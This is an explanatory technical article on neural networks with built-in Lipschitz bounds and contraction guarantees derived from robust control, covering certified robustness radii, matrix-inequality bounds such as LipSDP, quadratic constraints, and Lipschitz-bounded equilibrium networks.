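# Neural networks with built-in Lipschitz and stability guarantees from robust control

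## Lipschitz bounds, contraction and constraints built into a model

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes to fit a set of data. Ordinary training puts no limit on how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the input. If the network also has an internal state that it updates at every time step, ordinary training does not guarantee that the state settles down or even stays finite. In Lipschitz-bounded and contracting networks, a fixed formula computes the weights from a list of free parameters. Whatever values those parameters take, the network is guaranteed to have a stated limit on its sensitivity, a stated form of stability, or both.

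The formulas come from robust control, the part of control theory that deals with feedback systems whose components are only partly known. Ian Manchester, Ruigang Wang and Max Revay at the University of Sydney developed many of these formulas from 2020 onwards. Two practical problems motivate the work. Image classifiers can change their answer when an image is altered too slightly to see, and such altered images are called adversarial examples. Also, a model fitted to measurements of a stable system can be unstable, which *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (Manchester, Revay and Wang, 2021) describes as not uncommon.

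### Networks, slopes and Lipschitz bounds

A feedforward network passes its input x through a sequence of layers. With z₀ = x, layer k computes

zₖ₊₁ = σ(Wₖzₖ + bₖ),

and after m such layers the output is y = Wₘzₘ + bₘ. The matrices Wₖ hold the weights, the vectors bₖ are offsets called biases, and σ is a scalar function, the activation, which acts on each entry separately. Without σ the whole network would collapse into a single linear map.

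The theory assumes only that the activation σ is slope-restricted, meaning that its slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1, or 0 ≤ (σ(p) − σ(q))/(p − q) ≤ 1 whenever p ≠ q. ReLU, max(0, p), and tanh both satisfy this condition. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists the steepest slopes of common activations: 1 for ReLU and tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid, about 1.1 for Swish and about 1.13 for GELU. GELU and Swish would violate the lower bound even if they were rescaled to have a maximum slope of 1, because both decrease over part of the negative axis.

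A function f satisfies a Lipschitz bound γ if

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ γ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all x₁ and x₂,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. The smallest γ that works is the Lipschitz constant of f. For a matrix W it equals the largest singular value, also called the spectral norm, which is the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Slope-restricted activations never stretch differences, so multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives a valid bound for a whole network.

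The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the network's Lipschitz constant. For example, two layers with a ReLU between them might have diagonal weight matrices, the first with entries 2 and 1/2 and the second with entries 1/2 and 2. Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But the second matrix undoes the scaling of the first, so the network just applies ReLU to each input and its Lipschitz constant is 1. Wang and Manchester (2023) note in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with two layers. The practical compromise is to use a matrix inequality that covers all the layers at once, which gives much tighter bounds than the product.

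### From a margin to a certified radius

A classifier usually produces one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Suppose the score function has Lipschitz bound γ and an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input. The vector of scores then moves by at most γ‖δ‖. The difference between two particular scores can move by √2 times as much, since the worst case pushes one score down and the other up by equal amounts. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

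‖δ‖ < margin / (√2·γ).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With γ = 1, a top score of 2.1 and a next-highest score of 0.7 give a margin of 1.4 and a radius of 1.4/1.414, or about 0.99. With the same scores and γ = 10, the radius is about 0.099. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the radius, because γ grows tenfold along with the margin. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a somewhat sharper test that replaces the common factor √2·γ with a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes.

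*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. A standard network, ResNet-56, classified the image with a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so a large margin alone did not indicate safety. A network with Lipschitz constant at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24. The ResNet figures imply that its Lipschitz constant is at least 10.2/(0.07·√2), or roughly 100.

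A certificate of this kind shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier is wrong at x, it stays wrong throughout the certified ball. The proof also assumes exact real arithmetic, while the program that issues the certificate rounds numbers and often estimates norms. Brau and colleagues point to a common flaw in these estimates. The power method, a standard way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes γ too small and the radius too large.

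### Models with memory: contraction and gain

Many of the models in this field describe processes that unfold in time. A state-space model has a state x(t), an input u(t) and an output y(t), with

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), y(t) = g(x(t), u(t)).

The state is everything the model retains from the past. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, use a strong notion of stability for such models, called contraction. Start the model from two initial states a and b and apply the same input sequence to both. The model is contracting if there are constants K > 0 and α in [0, 1) such that the two state sequences satisfy

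‖xᵃ(t) − xᵇ(t)‖ ≤ K·αᵗ·‖a − b‖

for every pair of initial states and every input. The influence of the starting point dies out exponentially. K may exceed 1, so the trajectories may move apart for a while first. The property suits learned models because the user rarely knows the true initial state and wants to run the model on inputs that were not in the data.

Boundedness would be a much weaker requirement. Manchester and colleagues give the example of a recurrent network with sigmoid activations. Its state stays in a bounded region because the sigmoid's output is bounded, but its motion within that region can be chaotic, with neighbouring trajectories separating quickly.

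Contraction concerns the initial state, so sensitivity to the input needs a second measure, which can be either gain or incremental gain. The size of a whole signal, ‖u‖, is the square root of the sum of ‖u(t)‖² over time, and H is the map from input signals to output signals when the model starts from a fixed state, here zero. The gain of H is the smallest h with ‖H(u)‖ ≤ h‖u‖ for all u. The incremental gain is the smallest γ with ‖H(u) − H(v)‖ ≤ γ‖u − v‖ for all u and v, which is the Lipschitz constant of the map between signals. Incremental gain compares any two responses, while gain compares each response only with the response to zero input. *Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis* (Chaffey, Forni and Sepulchre, 2021) traces the incremental version to the dissertation of George Zames, a founder of the input-output approach to nonlinear systems.

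For a linear system the two numbers are equal, since H(u) − H(v) = H(u − v). For a nonlinear one they can be very different. The memoryless system y = u·sin(u²) has a gain of at most 1, because its output is never larger in magnitude than its input. But as u goes from 25.098 to 25.160, the sine swings from 1 to −1 and the output falls from about 25.1 to about −25.2. The output changes by about 50 for an input change of about 0.06, a ratio of roughly 800, and this ratio grows without limit for larger u.

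A feedback system can also have a finite gain but no Lipschitz bound, even when each of its parts is well behaved. In *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities*, Heath, Das and Carrasco (2025) describe one way this can happen. Suppose two inputs go on forever and the difference between them has finite size, but the difference between their outputs has infinite size. If both inputs are cut off at a time T, each has finite size and the gain bound applies to it, but the ratio of output difference to input difference grows without bound as T increases. Zames wanted a definition of stability that excludes systems "critically sensitive to small changes in inputs", such as changes due to noise.

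Heath and colleagues show that certain feedback loops stay insensitive to noise without a finite incremental gain, provided the other external signals settle to constant values. A learned model's future inputs are rarely guaranteed to settle this way, which is a good reason to require a finite incremental gain.

### Penalty, projection, parameterization

The simplest way to encourage one of these properties in a trained model is to add a penalty to the training loss. A typical penalty on a weight matrix W is (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖², where the norm is the Frobenius norm. It is zero exactly when the columns of W are orthonormal, in which case W has spectral norm 1. But training also has to fit the data, so the final weights may only come close to satisfying the constraint, and someone still has to check the finished model.

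Constrained optimization keeps the model inside the allowed set throughout training. A projection method takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the weights to the nearest allowed point. A barrier method adds a term to the loss that grows to infinity at the edge of the set. Both can satisfy the constraint exactly, but they require much more computation when the set is defined by matrix inequalities. Each projection is then an optimization problem of its own, and barrier methods need line searches and nested loops. Wang and Manchester report that such steps become a major bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons, which is a tiny network by present standards.

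The alternative is to change variables, using a differentiable map m that sends every vector φ of real numbers into the set Θ of weights with the desired property. Training then minimizes the loss of m(φ) over φ without constraints, so standard algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent work unaltered. This adds some computation, because training must evaluate and differentiate m at every step. After training, the user can compute the weights once and store them. Revay and colleagues also note that drawing φ at random gives random models that all have the property.

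A parameterization is convex if the allowed parameters form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed points stays in the set. It is direct, or free, if every real vector is allowed. It is complete if it reaches every model that satisfies the stated condition. Bullo, Coogan and colleagues use "direct" more narrowly in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, where a direct map must also be complete. It helps to keep the two properties separate, because a map that sends every φ to the zero matrix is free but useless, since it can produce only that one matrix.

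### One free parameter

The smallest interesting case has a single state:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), with a = tanh θ and y(t) = x(t).

The free parameter is θ. Since the range of tanh is the open interval (−1, 1), the parameterization is direct, and it is complete for stable models of this form.

With a = 0.5 (θ ≈ 0.549), the difference between the states of two copies of the model given the same input halves at each step, so after ten steps it is 1/1024 of its initial size. The model therefore satisfies the definition of contraction with K = 1 and α = 0.5. Unrolling the recursion from x(0) = 0 gives the state as u(t−1) + 0.5·u(t−2) + 0.25·u(t−3) + …, so the size of the output is at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 times the size of the input. A constant input of 1 moves the state through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 towards 2, so the ratio of output size to input size gets arbitrarily close to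 2 if the input lasts long enough. The gain is therefore exactly 2, and the incremental gain is the same because the model is linear.

If training adjusted a directly, a bad step of 0.6 would move it from 0.5 to 1.1, and differences would grow by a factor of about 2.6 every ten time steps. If training adjusts θ instead, even a step of 5 moves a only to about 0.99997, and no gradient step on θ can make the model unstable.

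Guaranteeing stability does not keep the gain small. In the example, the model is stable at a = 0.99997, but its gain is about 33,000. A limit γ on the gain must also be built in, for instance by multiplying the input by b = γ(1 − |a|)·tanh φ, where φ is a second free parameter. The gain is then γ·|tanh φ|, which is always below γ. Learning also slows as |a| approaches 1, because the derivative of a with respect to θ is 1 − a². In single-precision arithmetic, tanh 10 rounds to exactly 1, which violates the strict inequality |a| < 1.

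More important, the guarantee applies only to the learned function. Suppose the data come from a physical system (a "plant" in control engineering) whose true coefficient is 1.02. Fitting a = tanh θ to those data still gives a stable model, even though the plant diverges. Conclusions about the plant need further assumptions, such as a limit on the mismatch between plant and model.

### From numbers to matrices

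With several states the model becomes x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), and it is stable when all eigenvalues of the matrix A have magnitude below 1. The set of stable matrices is not convex. Manchester and colleagues give the example of [0.5, 2; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 2, 0.5], where semicolons separate rows. Both have largest eigenvalue 0.5, but their average, [0.25, 1; 1, 0.25], has an eigenvalue of 1.25 and is unstable. Applying tanh to each entry of A would not guarantee stability.

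The remedy uses positive definite matrices. A symmetric matrix P is positive definite, written P ≻ 0, if vᵀPv > 0 for every nonzero vector v, and positive semidefinite, written P ⪰ 0, if vᵀPv ≥ 0 for every v. A linear matrix inequality (LMI) requires a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns (constant terms are allowed) to be positive definite or semidefinite. The solutions of an LMI form a convex set.

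Positive definite matrices are also easy to produce. For any matrix X whatever and any ε > 0, the matrix XᵀX + εI is positive definite, because

vᵀ(XᵀX + εI)v = ‖Xv‖² + ε‖v‖² > 0.

This identity does for matrices what tanh did for a single number. To use it, Manchester and colleagues rewrite the model as Ex(t+1) = Fx(t) + Ku(t), so that A = E⁻¹F, and impose the LMI

H = [E + Eᵀ − P, −F; −Fᵀ, P] ≻ 0.

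Let Δ be the difference between two states and Δ₊ the difference one step later, under the same input. Multiplying H from both sides by the stacked vector (Δ₊, Δ) gives

2Δ₊ᵀ(EΔ₊ − FΔ) − Δ₊ᵀPΔ₊ + ΔᵀPΔ > 0.

The model equation gives EΔ₊ = FΔ, so the first term is zero. This leaves Δ₊ᵀPΔ₊ < ΔᵀPΔ, so the difference, measured with the weights in P, shrinks at every step and the model is contracting.

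The LMI is a convex parameterization. A direct one starts from any square matrix X of twice the state dimension and sets H = XᵀX + εI. The blocks of H then give the model: P is the lower right block, F is minus the upper right block, and E is half of H₁₁ + H₂₂ + S, where S = Y − Yᵀ for any square matrix Y. With one state, this gives a = −2h₁₂/(h₁₁ + h₂₂), which lies strictly between −1 and 1 for every positive definite H. Setting h₁₁ = h₂₂ = 2 and h₁₂ = −1 gives back a = 0.5.

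The construction can also produce every stable A. For a stable A there is a P ≻ 0 with P − AᵀPA ≻ 0, and setting E = P and F = PA satisfies the LMI. Multiplying E, F and P by the same sufficiently large number leaves A unchanged and makes the LMI hold with any fixed margin ε. The parameterization is redundant, however. For n states, X alone has 4n² entries while A has n², and many choices of X describe the same model.

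## From robust control to a matrix inequality for neural networks (1960s to 2020)

The stable linear models above contain no activations. The methods for handling activations come from an older question in control theory, the Lur'e problem. In a Lur'e system, the output v of a linear system passes through a nonlinear element φ and returns as an input w:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bw(t), v(t) = Cx(t), w(t) = φ(v(t)).

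The engineer knows the matrices A, B and C, but only the limits on the slope of φ, which might be a valve or a saturating amplifier. The engineer must decide whether the loop is stable for every φ within those limits. A recurrent neural network has the same form if φ stands for all its activations and the matrices hold its weights.

A loop can be stable when φ is replaced with a straight line, w = kv, for every k in the allowed range, and still have a sustained oscillation alongside its stable equilibrium when φ is nonlinear. Such loops disprove Mark Aizerman's 1949 conjecture that testing every k is enough when the limits apply to the ratio φ(v)/v. Later criteria, such as Popov's, rely on inequalities that the nonlinear element satisfies, and engineers could check these criteria on a plot of the linear part's frequency response. In 1962 and 1963, Vladimir Yakubovich and Rudolf Kalman linked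 such frequency conditions to the solvability of matrix inequalities, which computers could later solve efficiently.

### Quadratic constraints and contraction

An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) describes a component by an inequality instead of an equation. In its simplest form, it requires a fixed quadratic function of the component's input v and output w to have a nonnegative sum over time. For example, a gain of at most h means that the sum of h²‖v(t)‖² − ‖w(t)‖² is nonnegative. Passivity, roughly the property of not generating energy, means that the sum of v(t)ᵀw(t) is nonnegative. In *System analysis via integral quadratic constraints*, Megretski and Rantzer (1997) built a general stability theorem on this idea, which they trace to a 1967 paper by Yakubovich. An engineer describes each troublesome component by such constraints and proves stability for everything that satisfies them,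 including the real component. The attempt may fail even for a stable system if the constraints also admit much worse components.

A Lipschitz bound compares a network's responses to two inputs, so it needs the incremental form of an integral quadratic constraint (IQC), which replaces the signals v and w with the differences Δv and Δw between the two cases. The bound is an incremental IQC on the whole network, and the slope limits are incremental IQCs on its neurons. Certifying the network means deriving its quadratic inequality from those of its neurons.

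Contraction analysis, which Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine introduced to control in 1998, also studies differences, but infinitesimal ones. For a model x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), a tiny difference δ between two states evolves as δ(t+1) = J(t)δ(t), where J(t) is the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the state. *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis* (Lohmiller and Slotine, 2005) describes this as turning a nonlinear stability problem into a linear, time-varying one. If one matrix P ≻ 0 satisfies JᵀPJ ⪯ α²P for every state and input, with α < 1, then the length √(δᵀPδ) of every tiny difference is multiplied by at most α at each step. Adding up tiny differences along the line between two states extends this result to states that are far apart. Mathematicians had obtained closely related results in the 1950s.

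The classical alternative is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases as the system approaches a known equilibrium. Contraction doesn't require a known solution, so it still applies when a learned model runs on new inputs.

### Making nonlinear stable models convex

Testing a given model is easier than searching for one, because in a search both the model and its stability certificate are unknown and they multiply each other. Tobenkin, Manchester and Megretski (2017), in *Convex Parameterizations and Fidelity Bounds for Nonlinear Identification and Reduced-Order Modelling*, solved this problem with an implicit model,

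e(x(t+1)) = f(x(t), u(t)), y(t) = g(x(t), u(t)).

The functions e, f and g are weighted sums of fixed functions, for instance polynomials, and the weights are the unknowns. Take two states that differ by Δ, apply the same input, and write Δe, Δf and Δg for the differences in the three functions. The model is stable if, for some P ≻ 0 and a fixed μ > 0,

ΔfᵀP⁻¹Δf − ΔeᵀP⁻¹Δe + μ‖Δ‖² + ‖Δg‖² ≤ 0

for all pairs of states and all inputs. The reason is that Δe at the next step equals Δf now, so the quantity ΔeᵀP⁻¹Δe falls at every step.

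The first term is jointly convex in f and P, but the minus sign makes the second term concave. To remove it, Tobenkin and colleagues expand a square that cannot be negative, (Δe − PΔ)ᵀP⁻¹(Δe − PΔ) ≥ 0. This gives

−ΔeᵀP⁻¹Δe ≤ ΔᵀPΔ − 2ΔᵀΔe,

and the right-hand side is linear in the unknowns e and P. Substituting it for the concave term gives a stricter condition that is convex in e, f, g and P together. The new condition also implies 2ΔᵀΔe ≥ μ‖Δ‖², which makes e invertible, so the model has exactly one next state. For linear e and f, it reduces to an LMI of the same kind as the one for Ex(t+1) = Fx(t) + Ku(t).

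The stricter condition need not exclude useful models. Suppose x(t+1) = a(x(t), u(t)) can be proved stable, with some margin, using a constant matrix M. Setting e(x) = Mx, f = Ma and P = M makes Δe equal to PΔ, so the square is zero and the substitution is exact. The same model has many implicit forms, and the search needs to find only one that satisfies the convex condition. Tobenkin and colleagues used the method to simplify an electronic circuit model and to identify a pneumatic actuator from measurements.

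### Why the exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute

In the network y = W₁·ReLU(W₀x), each hidden neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. The network is therefore linear near almost every input, with matrix W₁DW₀, where D is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of W₁DW₀ over all the matrices D that occur, and n hidden neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ of them.

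Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard. A fast method for deciding whether the constant is below a given number could also be used to minimize concave quadratic functions over a hypercube, a problem already known to be NP-hard. The two problems are hard for a similar reason. The spectral norm is a convex function of D, so it is largest at a corner of a cube, and a search that changes one neuron at a time can stop at the wrong corner.

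The product of spectral norms avoids this search but assumes that every layer receives its own worst-case direction from the layer before. Scaman and Virmaux estimated the resulting error in an idealized case, where each weight matrix strongly stretches only one random direction. In wide layers, each activation layer reduces the true sensitivity by a factor of about π relative to the product. With five weight matrices and four activation layers between them, the product is too large by a factor of about π⁴, or 97. The directions in trained networks are not independent, so this factor is closer to a best case for improvement than a prediction.

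### The 2019 matrix inequality

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, applied incremental quadratic constraints to get a much better bound in polynomial time. Their method, LipSDP, is easiest to follow for one hidden layer,

v = W₀x + b₀, w = σ(v), y = W₁w + b₁.

Compare two inputs whose difference is Δx. For neuron i, the slope restriction says that Δwᵢ = sᵢΔvᵢ for some sᵢ between 0 and 1. The product Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) equals sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)Δvᵢ², which cannot be negative. Multiplying the inequality for each neuron by a number λᵢ > 0 and adding the results gives

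(Δv − Δw)ᵀΛΔw ≥ 0,

where Λ is the diagonal matrix with entries λᵢ. This is the incremental quadratic constraint for the whole layer, and Λ is its multiplier.

The biases cancel in differences, so Δv = W₀Δx and Δy = W₁Δw. The Lipschitz bound γ requires γ²‖Δx‖² − ‖W₁Δw‖² ≥ 0. It is enough to find a Λ such that

γ²‖Δx‖² − ‖W₁Δw‖² ≥ 2(W₀Δx − Δw)ᵀΛΔw

for all vectors Δx and Δw, because the right-hand side is nonnegative whenever the two vectors come from the network. Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic function of the stacked vector (Δx, Δw), and it is nonnegative everywhere exactly when

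[γ²I, −W₀ᵀΛ; −ΛW₀, 2Λ − W₁ᵀW₁] ⪰ 0.

With the weights fixed, this is an LMI in γ² and Λ. Minimizing γ² subject to it is a semidefinite program, a problem that minimizes a linear function under an LMI, and standard solvers find its global minimum. The minimized γ may exceed the true Lipschitz constant, because the inequality must also hold for pairs (Δx, Δw) that no inputs to the network can produce.

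Deeper networks need one such term per layer. In the earlier notation, with Δz₀ = Δx, the condition becomes

γ²‖Δx‖² − ‖WₘΔzₘ‖² ≥ Σₖ 2(WₖΔzₖ − Δzₖ₊₁)ᵀΛₖΔzₖ₊₁,

where k runs from 0 to m − 1. Each term involves only two neighbouring layers, so the corresponding matrix has nonzero blocks only on its diagonal and right beside it.

In the earlier example with diagonal weights (2, 1/2) and (1/2, 2), giving each neuron its own multiplier lowers the bound from 4, the product bound, to 1, the exact Lipschitz constant. The LMI splits into one condition per neuron, and Λ = diag(1/4, 4) satisfies both with γ = 1. If both neurons have to share one multiplier, the best choice is λ = 2.125, which gives γ = 2.125. Fazlyab and colleagues offer such sharing, with one multiplier per layer, as a variant that needs less computation.

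Computing time limits the method. With a separate multiplier for each neuron, the program took about 5 seconds for 500 hidden neurons in one layer and about 735 seconds for 3,000, so six times as many neurons took roughly 140 times as long. Fazlyab and colleagues also computed a bound for a network of 500 layers and 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds, but this brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

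### The absolute value as a network

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| is a network with two hidden neurons and weights W₀ = [1; −1] and W₁ = [1, 1]. Both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is 2, although the actual constant is 1.

With Λ = I, the matrix in the LMI is

[γ², −1, 1; −1, 1, −1; 1, −1, 1],

and its quadratic function is

γ²Δx² − 2Δx(Δw₁ − Δw₂) + (Δw₁ − Δw₂)² = (γ² − 1)Δx² + (Δx − Δw₁ + Δw₂)².

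This is nonnegative for all Δx, Δw₁ and Δw₂ exactly when γ ≥ 1. The LMI therefore gives the exact Lipschitz constant.

The product bound is too large here because it ignores signs. When x increases, the input to the first neuron rises and the input to the second falls by the same amount. W₁ reaches its full norm only when both hidden values change equally and in the same direction. The slope constraints rule this out, because a nondecreasing activation cannot turn a rise and a fall into two changes in the same direction.

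### An error about repeated activations

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a richer set of multipliers, intended to give the most accurate version of their method, but the lemma behind it is false. They argued that because every neuron uses the same function σ, pairs of neurons should also satisfy a slope constraint. They therefore added multiples of (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ to the diagonal matrix Λ, where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.

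*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample to the lemma with two ReLU neurons. The first neuron's input goes from −1.5 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1, so Δv = (1.5, 1). The first neuron's output stays at 0 and the second's rises from 0 to 1, so Δw = (0, 1). Under the lemma, with T = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ in place of Λ, 2(Δv − Δw)ᵀTΔw should be nonnegative, but it equals −3 (the paper prints −2, which is also negative).

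The slope restriction applies to two values of the same function, so σ(v₁) − σ(v₂) lies between 0 and v₁ − v₂. A Lipschitz proof, however, works with increments. Neuron i turns the increment Δvᵢ into σ(vᵢ + Δvᵢ) − σ(vᵢ), by a rule that depends on the starting point vᵢ. In the counterexample, the larger input increment produces the smaller output increment, which would be impossible if a single nondecreasing function mapped input increments to output increments. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020) explain the error this way in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*. The richer multipliers came from stability analysis of systems with repeated nonlinearities. The 2019 proof established the inequality for one repeated function, then applied it to shifted functions that differ from neuron to neuron.

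The mistake can produce Lipschitz bounds that are far too small. Pauli and colleagues give the example of the network tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, which closely follows the cosine between −π/2 and π/2. Its weights can be written as W₀ = [−1; −1] and W₁ = [−1, 1], so choosing T = W₁ᵀW₁ gives TW₀ = 0. The LMI then holds for every γ > 0, which would imply that the network is constant, but its steepest slope is about 0.93.

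The diagonal version of the theorem is correct, and the main comparison on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, used only diagonal multipliers. Its bounds were tighter than those of two earlier methods. However, the 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still states the theorem with the wider set of multipliers. Anyone implementing the bound should use only diagonal ones.

### Training under the inequality

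Certifying a trained network is a convex problem, but training one under the same bound is not, because the weights become unknowns too. Consider y = w₁·ReLU(w₀x), whose Lipschitz constant is |w₀w₁|. The weights (4, 1/4) and (1/4, 4) both give a constant of 1, but their average, (2.125, 2.125), gives about 4.5. The matrix inequality is also non-convex during training, because it contains the product ΛW₀ of two unknowns.

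A change of variables makes the constraint convex. Wang and Manchester write it, for one hidden layer, in terms of Ŵ₀ = ΛW₀ as

[γI, −Ŵ₀ᵀ, 0; −Ŵ₀, 2Λ, −W₁ᵀ; 0, −W₁, γI] ⪰ 0,

where Λ has absorbed a factor 1/γ. This is linear in Ŵ₀, Λ and W₁, and W₀ = Λ⁻¹Ŵ₀ gives back the original weights. In the scalar example with γ = 1, the two networks have λ = 1/16 and λ = 16, which makes ŵ₀ equal to 1/4 and 4. Averaging λ, ŵ₀ and w₁ now gives w₀ ≈ 0.265 and w₁ = 2.125, a network with Lipschitz constant of about 0.56. But the training loss still depends on the original weights, and every training step has to keep the large matrix positive semidefinite.

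Pauli and colleagues avoided the product ΛW₀ by holding Λ fixed, for example at a value from an already trained network. This loosens the bound but makes the constraint linear in the weights. They trained with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps two copies of the weights. One step reduces the training loss for the first copy, the next solves a semidefinite program for the second, and a third adjusts a penalty that pulls the copies together. A user can either penalize the Lipschitz bound or prescribe its value. If the value is prescribed, only the second copy is guaranteed to satisfy the bound during training.

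On MNIST, with images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels and 50 hidden neurons, the method lowered the certified bound from 96.6 to 8.74, while accuracy fell only from 96.65% to 96.45%. An ordinary penalty on the squared weights gave a similar bound, 9.49, but cut accuracy to 90.58%. Training took 2,566 seconds instead of 56.4, about 45 times as long. Revay and colleagues round this to almost 50 times and attribute it to the complexity of the semidefinite program. The timings in the paper by Pauli and colleagues suggest that the program is only part of the explanation. The loss step averaged 365 seconds and the semidefinite step 111, so repeatedly minimizing the loss took most of the time on this small network, though the semidefinite step becomes the bottleneck as networks grow.

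Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, did not have to fix the multiplier. They treated a recurrent network as a Lur'e system and combined the implicit form with the change of variables:

Ex(t+1) = Fx(t) + B₁w(t) + B₂u(t), Λv(t) = C̃x(t) + D̃u(t) + b, w(t) = σ(v(t)).

The multiplier Λ is now part of the model. In the tutorial by Manchester and colleagues, the contraction condition for such models takes the form

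[E + Eᵀ − P, −F, −B₁; −Fᵀ, P, −C̃ᵀ; −B₁ᵀ, −C̃, 2Λ] ≻ 0.

The upper left part is the LMI for stable linear models, and the proof of contraction follows the same steps. Multiplying the matrix from both sides by (Δ₊, Δ, Δw) and applying the model equation gives

ΔᵀPΔ − Δ₊ᵀPΔ₊ > 2(C̃Δ − ΛΔw)ᵀΔw ≥ 0.

The last inequality is the slope constraint again, because C̃Δ = ΛΔv. A larger matrix inequality of the same kind bounds the incremental gain. Both matrix inequalities are jointly convex in the model, the multiplier and P, and the set of contracting models contains every stable linear model.

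Training still needed a barrier term, −α·log det M, for each matrix M that had to stay positive definite, and a line search to shorten any step that would have left the allowed set. With ten states, each pass through the data took twice as long as for an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network without such guarantees. The computation required rises quickly with network size, and Revay and colleagues call barriers and projections a major bottleneck even for networks of about 100 activations.

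Writing the matrix as XᵀX + εI would remove the barrier, but XᵀX generally has nonzero entries everywhere, and the block 2Λ must be diagonal. Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium networks (LBENs) let hidden neurons feed into one another, which fills in the block's off-diagonal entries. For ordinary feedforward networks, a factorization introduced in 2023 keeps the required zeros.

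## Equilibrium networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound (2020)

An equilibrium network has no sequence of layers. Its hidden neurons form one vector z, which solves an equation with z on both sides:

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), y = Cz + c.

W holds the weights between hidden neurons, U multiplies the input x, and C produces the output. These models are also called implicit networks and deep equilibrium models.

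A deep feedforward network is the special case in which each neuron receives signals only from the layer before. With two hidden layers, stacked as z = (z₁, z₂), the weights are

W = [0, 0; W₁, 0], U = [W₀; 0], C = [0, W₂].

Solving the equation from top to bottom is then the usual forward pass. In *Implicit Deep Learning*, El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues (2019) write residual and unrolled recurrent networks in the same form. A general W also lets neurons feed back into one another in loops.

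The Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium network (LBEN) of Revay and colleagues computes W from free parameters. For any values of these parameters, the equation has exactly one solution for each input, and the network satisfies a chosen Lipschitz bound γ.

### Three conditions for a unique solution

If a network has loops, its equation may have several solutions or none. For example, a single ReLU neuron with a self-connection of weight 2 satisfies z = max(0, 2z + b). If b = −1, both z = 0 and z = 1 are solutions. If b = 1, there is no solution, because z = 0 would require 0 = 1 and a positive z would have to equal −1. A network is well-posed if its equation has exactly one solution for every input and bias.

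El Ghaoui and colleagues replace every entry of W with its absolute value and require the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix |W| to be below 1. Repeatedly applying z ← σ(Wz + Ux + b) then converges to the solution. The eigenvalue condition is not convex in W, so for training they use a stricter condition, which requires the absolute values in each row of W to sum to less than 1. (The LBEN paper describes the eigenvalue condition as a condition on the spectral norm, which is a different quantity.)

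*Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (Winston and Kolter, 2020) instead requires that 2I − W − Wᵀ ≻ 0. This condition depends on the signs of the weights, so a neuron with a self-connection of −5 satisfies it but fails the eigenvalue condition.

Revay and colleagues add a multiplier, a positive diagonal matrix Λ that the designer or the training algorithm may choose:

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ≻ 0.

Two neurons are enough to show the difference. Let W₁₂ = 4 and set the other entries of W to zero. Neuron 2 feeds neuron 1 and nothing feeds back, so this is a plain chain and its equation always has exactly one solution. But

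2I − W − Wᵀ = [2, −4; −4, 2]

has determinant −12, so the unweighted condition fails. With Λ = diag(1, α), the matrix becomes [2, −4; −4, 2α], whose determinant is 4α − 16. Every α above 4 therefore satisfies the weighted condition. The chain also passes the eigenvalue test, since both eigenvalues of |W| are zero, but it fails the row-sum test used in training.

Any W that satisfies either of the other two conditions also satisfies the weighted one. Winston and Kolter's condition is the special case Λ = I. If the largest eigenvalue of |W| is below 1, a standard result on nonnegative matrices gives a Λ for which zᵀΛ(I − |W|)z is positive for all nonzero z. The same Λ works for W, because zᵀΛ(I − W)z is at least as large as |z|ᵀΛ(I − |W|)|z|, which is positive.

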